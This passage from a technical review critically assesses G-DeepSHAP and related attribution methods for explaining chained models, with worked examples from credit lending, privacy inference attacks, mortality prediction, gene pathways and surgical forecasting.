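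The explanations also showed which features were behind the two scores. Explaining the bank's model alone gave a lot of credit to the fraud score and the credit score. The backward pass moved much of the fraud score's credit to the age of the applicant's oldest account, and older accounts counted in the applicant's favour. The credit score relied on the number of months since the last missed payment, and a *low* number counted in the applicant's favour.

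Taken literally, the last result means that a recent missed payment helps an applicant. A likely reason is that FICO's data uses negative codes for people with no missed payments on record, so the most reliable payers have the lowest values in a plot. The attribution may describe the model correctly, but a bank would mislead applicants if it gave them the attribution without translating the codes.

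With only 22 inputs, the researchers could also have measured the method's errors against the exact values. For one applicant and one baseline there are $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, spliced cases, few enough to run through three small models. The article reports ablation results and speeds for the lending test, but not how far the method's values were from the exact ones, so it doesn't show how often errors like the fivefold one occur in practice.

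### Can only this method work across companies?

Chen and colleagues write that G-DeepSHAP is the only approach they know of that can explain a series of models owned by separate institutions. They argue that model-agnostic methods need access to every model, and that companies won't share theirs. But these methods need only a model's outputs for altered inputs, which a credit company could provide through a query service while keeping the model's code and weights on its own computers.

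In the lending experiment, such an exchange could produce exact Shapley values. For each baseline, the credit-score company would calculate its score for all $2^9=512$ mixtures of the applicant's nine inputs and the baseline's. The fraud-score company would do the same for its $2^3=8$ mixtures. With these two lists of scores, the bank could calculate the whole chain's output for every mixture of the applicant's and the baseline's inputs without seeing either company's model.

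This would not scale to real scores with hundreds of inputs, for which the bank would have to sample mixtures and accept some noise. It would also reveal far more about the credit model, since 100 baselines would require 51,200 scores for each applicant instead of nine attributions. Other methods are therefore possible, but G-DeepSHAP has the advantage of needing only one small exchange.

Another drawback of G-DeepSHAP is that it needs shared baseline applicants, so the companies must agree to match their records on the same people. A query service could instead fill in the missing values from the score company's own records, but each baseline would then no longer be one person's complete record.

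### What the exchanged numbers reveal

A company can reveal information about its model even if the model stays on its own computers, and the 2022 article doesn't prove any privacy guarantee. The credit company knows its score for the applicant and for each baseline, so it can tell from the credits it receives how strongly the bank's model responds to changes in the score. The bank learns which inputs matter to the credit score and by how much. Over many applicants, each could learn roughly how the other's model works.

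The attributions can also reveal the applicant's data. If the credit score is linear with weights $w_i$, the attribution for input $i$ is $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar b_i)$, where $\bar b_i$ is the input's average over the baselines. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can solve for the input:

$$x_i=\bar b_i+\frac{\phi_i}{w_i}.$$

*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports Toma and Kikuchi's finding that an attacker can reconstruct the private input to a linear regression without error from its exact Shapley values. For other models the attacker has to estimate the input. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) describes two ways to do this, one that trains an attack model on other people's data and one that needs no background data. According to *SoK*, such attacks on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM generally worked best against neural networks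 and recovered the most important inputs most reliably.

*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* lists the randomness of sampled explanations as one obstacle to such attacks. G-DeepSHAP removes this obstacle because it gives the same answer every time for a fixed set of baselines, although that stability is also what makes it attractive. In the lending chain, the main risk is that the bank could recover details the credit company never meant to share. Neither study tested G-DeepSHAP, so the size of this risk is unknown.

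The law increasingly requires lenders to give some explanation despite trade secrets. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised its ruling on a mobile operator's refusal to give a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company must explain which personal data it used and how, in a way the customer can understand. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The court added that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. An attribution doesn't show this directly, because it divides up a difference from other applicants without identifying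 what change would reverse the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal in what Chen's dissertation calls "adverse action notices". The Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles refused applicants to the credit score the lender used and the main factors that lowered it, so many of them already learn more than the fact that their score mattered. But Chen and colleagues point out that many newer consumer scores fall outside both laws.

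### Other methods built for mixed chains

The closest alternative comes from ZestFinance, a lending-software company. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends integrated gradients to models whose output can jump. The method follows a straight line from one case to another. Where the output changes smoothly along the line, the method adds up slopes, as integrated gradients does. Where the line crosses a tree's threshold, it assigns the whole jump to the input that crossed. If several inputs cross at the same point, it divides the jump among them with the Shapley formula.

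Merrill and colleagues, who had also applied for patents in this area, call it "the only correct method" for mixed models under a small set of axioms. These include efficiency, symmetry and *insensitivity to remote change*, which requires credit to depend only on how the model behaves close to the line. Shapley values violate this last axiom because they use spliced cases far from the line. The uniqueness proof doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong, because someone who prefers them has no reason to accept that axiom.

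They correctly object that someone using Shapley values has to choose what an absent input means, and that different choices give different answers. But their own method also depends on the choice of a straight line.

A more serious limit is that the proof covers only models whose jumps occur at fixed values of single inputs, as when trees feed a neural network. If a neural network feeds a tree, the tree's threshold applies to a mixture of the inputs, so the boundary is slanted or curved. Merrill and colleagues suggest dividing the credit according to the direction the boundary faces, but they say their proof doesn't extend to this case. The proof therefore doesn't cover the digit chain or the lending chain, which both end in trees that take a neural network's output.

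The earlier example with three equally important inputs shows how the methods differ. The tree returns 10 if $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1.5 and $x_3$ exceeds 0.5, and all three inputs go from 0 to 1. Along the straight line, $x_3$ crosses its threshold first, when the output cannot yet change. The jump comes later, when $x_1+x_2$ reaches 1.5. With the suggested extension, the results are:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
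|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| G-DeepSHAP | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Generalized Integrated Gradients | 5 | 5 | 0 |

All three rows add up to 10. Generalized Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to $x_3$, even though the output would have stayed at 0 without it. This follows from the method's axioms, but it would be a strange explanation to give an applicant.

Merrill and colleagues' experiments were small. On a toy problem with two overlapping ovals, their attributions matched the layout of the data better than those of TreeExplainer, the software behind TreeSHAP. On forest-cover data, their method handled combinations of trees and neural networks, but they had no correct attributions to compare the results with. In the digit and lending tests, Chen and colleagues compared G-DeepSHAP only with KernelSHAP, IME and LIME, so those tests don't show whether it works better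 than Merrill and colleagues' method.

Two methods from 2025 address related problems. One, *XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025), changes the ensemble instead of explaining an existing one. It computes Shapley values for each base model and trains the final model on those values. With a support vector machine as the final model, it matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary stacking on 16 of 17 classification datasets, and it did better on 11 of 12 regression datasets.

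Their description of the result as inherently explainable is only partly true. Each input to the final model belongs to a named original input, but the Shapley value of, say, income in a base model can also depend on the applicant's age, so credit that the final model gives to "income" may partly belong to age. XStacking is also of little use for explaining an existing chain, because a bank would have to retrain its model and obtain attributions from the score company for every past applicant.

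*MbExplainer* (Golgoon et al., 2025) covers networks that learn from graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, and pass their output to a second model that combines it with ordinary inputs. In an example from the preprint, *MBExplainer* (2024), the graph network summarised each chemical compound in eight numbers. The second model used these numbers and seven atom counts to predict whether the compound causes mutations.

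MbExplainer returns the node features, extra inputs and part of the graph that matter most, and gives each of the three its own Shapley value. It finds them by searching through many candidates and querying the whole chain, so it needs no rule for passing credit through each type of model. It produces a short list rather than dividing the whole prediction among the inputs, which may suit a chemist looking for a suspicious group of atoms better than a lender who has to account for a whole decision.

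## What has it shown about medical and biological models?

Chen, Lundberg and Lee tried their method on models of mortality, Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer. With two other researchers, they also built a system that forecasts dangerous events during surgery. These projects produced a sensible way to choose baselines and a useful way to examine a model's errors, but little new medical knowledge. Several of them never pass credit from one model to another.

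### Comparing an older man with other older men

An attribution depends on the comparison group. To show how much, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether someone will die within 15 years. The data came from NHANES I, a US health survey of people aged 25 to 74, and from death certificates the survey's organisers collected later. The network has an AUC of 0.872.

The researchers explained a model's prediction for a 74-year-old man twice. When they compared him with 1,000 random people from the training data, his age and gender received much of the credit, because many of those people were younger or female. When they compared him with 1,000 men over 60, gender received none, age received less, and physical activity received much more.

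Gender's credit had to drop to zero because gender now matched every baseline. The rise in credit for physical activity is harder to interpret. In the 2021 preprint, Chen and colleagues wrote that older people are less active than the general population, so an active person compares more favourably with them. The 2022 article suggests instead that exercise lengthens active life, particularly in older people. That would explain the rise only if the model had learned a stronger effect of exercise in old age, whereas the preprint's explanation depends on who is in the comparison group. One could separate the two by choosing older baselines who are as active as the general population. If activity kept its larger credit, the model must treat it as more important for older men.

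Choosing a comparison group by hand leaves room for arbitrary choices, so the researchers proposed k-means clustering. This method sorts people into $k$ groups whose members lie close to their group's average:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{\hat x\in C_i}\lVert \hat x-\mu_i\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat x$ holds only a few chosen features of a person, and $\mu_i$ is the average of cluster $C_i$. The baselines come from the cluster whose average is nearest to the explicand. The researchers used age and gender with $k=8$ and obtained a cluster of 1,137 men aged 62 to 75. The user still has to choose the features, their scales and the number of clusters. If age is in years and gender is 0 or 1, differences in age will far outweigh differences in gender.

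Chen and colleagues recommend clustering on meaningful features that people cannot change, such as age, because a patient can't act on learning that his age raises his risk. Using similar baselines may also produce fewer unrealistic combinations of features when the method mixes values from two cases. But clustering on a feature removes most of its credit, however much the model relies on it. If a lender compared each applicant only with others of the same gender, gender would get zero credit even if the model directly penalised women.

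The researchers then ran an ablation test on the men in the cluster, replacing their highest-ranked inputs with the average for older men. Rankings based on older male baselines did much better than rankings based on the general population, for both positive and negative attributions. The test is biased towards this result because the replacement values come from the same group as the older male baselines. It confirms that the attributions explain how a man differs from other older men, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but not that this is the right comparison for a doctor, who may well want to know how much of a patient's risk comes from age.

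Meyer, Mejia and colleagues (2025) also used age-matched baselines in *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine*. They developed a neural network using 59,741 blood samples from healthy patients at a Bangkok hospital. The final version estimates a person's age from six blood markers and their sex. An estimate above someone's real age is meant as a sign of faster ageing. To explain an estimate, the researchers compared each patient with healthy people within about two years of the patient's age.

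For patients with chronic kidney disease, creatinine contributed most to the higher estimated age. This was an easy test, because creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys filter out, and doctors use it to diagnose the disease.

Meyer and colleagues used the DeepExplainer tool from the SHAP software. They cite the 2017 SHAP paper but not the 2022 article. They believe they were the first to systematically combine age-matched baselines with a correction that centres each explanation on the patient's actual age. The correction may be new, but Chen and colleagues had published a similar way of matching baselines three years earlier. Because the ageing clock is a single network, the work supports the choice of baselines but not the method for explaining a series of models.

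### Explaining a model's mistakes

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. If a model gives someone a probability $p$ of dying, a common loss is $-\ln p$ if they die and $-\ln(1-p)$ if they survive. Chen and colleagues treat this formula as one more model at the end of the series. The attributions then show which inputs made a prediction better or worse.

Suppose a model gave someone a 20% chance of dying and they died. The baseline's predicted chance is 50%. With the outcome fixed at death, the loss is 1.61 for the explicand and 0.69 for the baseline, a difference of 0.92. Boosted trees usually work in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are −1.39 for the explicand and 0 for the baseline. The rate is therefore

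$$\frac{1.61-0.69}{-1.39-0}\approx-0.66.$$

If TreeSHAP assigns the person's weight −1 in log-odds, weight is assigned about +0.66 of the loss, which means that weight made the prediction worse. The same rescaling can convert attributions for log-odds into attributions for probabilities. In the preprint's example, this conversion changed the order of the most important inputs.

This kind of series is easy to explain because the trees pass only one number to the loss formula, so the method doesn't have to divide credit among several intermediate values. For a single baseline, it multiplies every attribution by the same rate.

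The main test used NHANES data from 1999 to 2014, released in eight two-year cycles. Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees on the first five cycles to predict mortality and tested them on the last three. They then simulated a data error by converting weights in the last two cycles from kilograms to pounds, which multiplied each recorded value by 2.2.

According to the preprint, the false weights lowered the AUC only from 0.868 to 0.860, a drop that would be easy to miss. Ordinary attributions for weight kept roughly the same shape as in the training data. Loss attributions showed the error more clearly, because the false weights greatly increased the model's loss for many of the people who died.

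The error was not clearly visible among survivors. The model treated higher weight as protective, so the false weights lowered its predictions of death. This made the predictions worse for people who died but made them look better for people who survived.

A plot of the recorded weights would also have exposed the error, and sooner, because nobody can calculate the loss until they know who died. Loss attributions add information about whether a change in the data harms the predictions. The researchers knew which variable they had altered, but someone monitoring a real model would have to check every variable, and the test doesn't show how many false alarms they would get. According to the preprint, earlier work on TreeSHAP had already used loss attributions to monitor models.

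Chen and colleagues also looked for a real change in the data. The model's loss was much higher in the later cycles than in the training data. Blood lead's ordinary attributions looked similar in both, but its loss attributions were much higher in the later cycles. The researchers took the ten people in each set with the largest loss attributions for blood lead and replaced their lead levels with an average. This changed the loss more in the later cycles, so they concluded that blood lead helps explain the model's worse performance.

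That conclusion needs a better comparison. A flexible model usually makes smaller errors on the people it was trained on than on new people, even if nothing has changed over time. Loss attributions for people from 1999 to 2008 who were not in its training data would have separated this effect from a real shift. Ten extreme cases from each set are also weak evidence about the thousands of others.

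A broader ablation test covered 1,000 people. Replacing the inputs that loss attributions identified as increasing the loss lowered the average loss. Replacing those identified as reducing it raised the loss far more than replacing inputs chosen by ordinary attributions. This advantage is unsurprising, because loss attributions use the true outcome. The comparison with IME, KernelSHAP and LIME is more informative, because they were also used to explain the loss. G-DeepSHAP was about a hundred times faster than these methods. It was the best at finding the inputs that had reduced the loss and nearly matched the best method at finding those that had increased it.

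### Reading credit in the middle of a stack

The 2021 preprint also describes a stacked ensemble for the 1999–2014 mortality data. Five neural networks each predicted mortality, and a final model combined their predictions. Chen and colleagues tried a plain average, logistic regression and boosted trees as the final model. Boosted trees performed best, followed by logistic regression and then the average, which still outperformed every individual network.

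G-DeepSHAP shows how much credit each network receives before passing that credit back to the original inputs. Logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks and gave less weight to two others. The boosted trees were stranger, because a high prediction from one of the two best networks lowered their final prediction of mortality.

An explanation in terms of age or blood pressure would hide this detail, but it doesn't mean that the network was wrong. All five networks predicted the same outcome, so their predictions probably rose and fell together, and the trees may have used one to correct the others. Splicing can also produce combinations of five predictions that rarely occur. When the researchers passed the credit back to the original inputs, the explanations for most of the models were similar and reasonable.

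### From genes to pathways

Gene expression data record how active thousands of genes are, often for far fewer patients than genes. Separate credits for each gene are hard to interpret, so Chen and colleagues added a *group rescale rule* that combines the credits of genes in the same biological pathway.

The obvious approach is to add them up, but a gene can belong to several pathways. Suppose genes $a$, $b$ and $c$ have credits of 2, 1 and 1, and the pathways are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. The pathway sums are 3 and 2, which total 5, although the genes share only 4. The rule multiplies both sums by 4/5, giving 2.4 and 1.6. If $\phi^0_{G_j}$ is the plain sum for group $j$, the calculation is

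$$\phi_{G_j}=\phi^0_{G_j}\times\frac{\sum_i\phi_i}{\sum_l\phi^0_{G_l}}.$$

The article appears to print this fraction upside down. Multiplying by 5/4 would give 3.75 and 2.5, moving the total further from 4. Genes in no pathway go into a residual group so that their credit isn't lost.

The rule can fail badly when some credits are negative. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ now have credits of 3, −2 and 0, the genes' total is 1, but the pathway sums are 1 and −2, which total −1. The rule therefore multiplies both sums by −1, and $\{b,c\}$ gets a credit of +2 even though neither of its genes raised the prediction. If the pathway sums add up to 0, the rule requires dividing by 0.

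Splitting each gene's credit equally among its pathways would avoid both problems, giving $\{a,b\}$ a credit of 2 and $\{b,c\}$ −1. Chen and colleagues mention that their rule could allow this by weighting genes unequally, but they didn't try it.

They applied the rule to two models. One predicted Alzheimer's disease from data collected in two long-running studies of ageing, with an AUC of 0.959. The other predicted breast cancer tumour stage, with an AUC of 0.932. (In the abstract of the first preprint, Chen et al. called the breast cancer outcome "histologic grade", which describes how abnormal the cells look and not how far the cancer has spread.)

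To judge the explanations, the researchers looked for earlier studies that agreed with them:

| Model | Important genes or pathways | Support that the researchers cite |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | *SERPINA3* | Overactive in prion diseases |
| Alzheimer's | *UBTD2* | Linked to frontotemporal dementia |
| Alzheimer's | Glyoxylate and dicarboxylate metabolism | Metabolic markers in a transgenic animal model |
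| Alzheimer's | TCA cycle, part of how cells produce energy | Abnormal in the brains of people with Alzheimer's |
| Alzheimer's | Purine metabolism | Altered early in the disease |
| Breast cancer | *UBE2C* | Higher in larger, higher-grade tumours |
| Breast cancer | Ubiquitin–proteasome pathways, which break down proteins | Involve many proteins relevant to the disease |
| Breast cancer | Purine metabolism | Differs between cell lines that spread more and less |

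This is weak evidence, because the researchers searched for support after seeing the results. Scientists have studied both diseases so heavily that one could probably find a relevant paper for many other genes and pathways. The papers cited for the two Alzheimer's genes concern other brain diseases. Purine metabolism appears for both Alzheimer's and breast cancer, which may reflect its general role in cells. It is also a large pathway, and the rule does not adjust for the number of genes in a group.

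A stronger test would compare the top pathways with random groups of genes of the same size, or repeat the analysis after shuffling the diagnoses. The article's main text reports neither. Lundberg, Chen and Lee acknowledge that comparing explanations with earlier literature tests the model and the attributions together and makes it hard to compare methods rigorously. Even so, they write that the results demonstrate their rule "identifies important pathways".

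It is also unclear what kind of model was explained, because the article describes two neural networks, while the preprint's appendix describes boosted trees with the same AUCs, explained with TreeSHAP. The credits for individual genes are exact if the appendix is right, but DeepLIFT approximations if the article is. Either way, each disease has only one model, so the experiment tests the group rule but not the passing of credit between models.

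### Vital signs during surgery

The surgical system, PHASE, is the series mentioned earlier in which neural networks feed their hidden values to boosted trees. Chen, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, using data from more than 50,000 operations at two hospitals. They trained each of its fifteen LSTM networks to predict the next five minutes of one signal, such as blood oxygen or heart rate. The trees also received six fixed facts about the patient, including age and weight.

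Combining the two types of model produced better forecasts than using either alone. The researchers estimate that PHASE would catch about 19% of episodes of low blood oxygen, compared with 15% for an earlier tree model with hand-designed inputs, if the same share of each system's alarms were correct.

They explained it by applying TreeSHAP to the final trees and adding up the credits for each signal's 200 hidden values, rather than by using G-DeepSHAP. Chen's dissertation also says they used the tree algorithms. Adding up the credits works because each LSTM takes only one signal as input, so all 200 of its values come from that signal. The sums also preserve the total credit.

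However, these explanations can favour signals over simpler inputs such as age, because PHASE represents a signal with 200 values and age with one. Suppose a forecast rises by 9 only if two hidden values from the blood oxygen network and the patient's age all change. TreeSHAP gives each of the three a credit of 3, so blood oxygen gets 6 and age gets 3. If blood oxygen counted as one input, blood oxygen and age would each get 4.5.

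The explanations matched what anaesthetists would expect. Blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide and the oxygen content of the inhaled gas were among the most important inputs for forecasting low blood oxygen. Exhaled carbon dioxide mattered most for forecasting low carbon dioxide, and blood pressure readings for forecasting high or low blood pressure. The important inputs for forecasting the use of phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, included blood pressure, heart rate and age.

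These results are reassuring but unsurprising, since the last hour of a signal should help predict its next five minutes. The explanation can show that blood oxygen raised the predicted risk, but not whether the cause was a sudden dip or a slow decline, which is what an anaesthetist would most want to know.

G-DeepSHAP could carry the credit back through each LSTM to the sixty individual readings. It would be even more useful if a single network read all fifteen signals, because its hidden values would mix the signals and adding up the credits would no longer give the credit for each one. Chen and colleagues tested such a network and found that separate networks made better forecasts. The separate networks also allow PHASE to be explained at the level of whole signals without a method for series of models.
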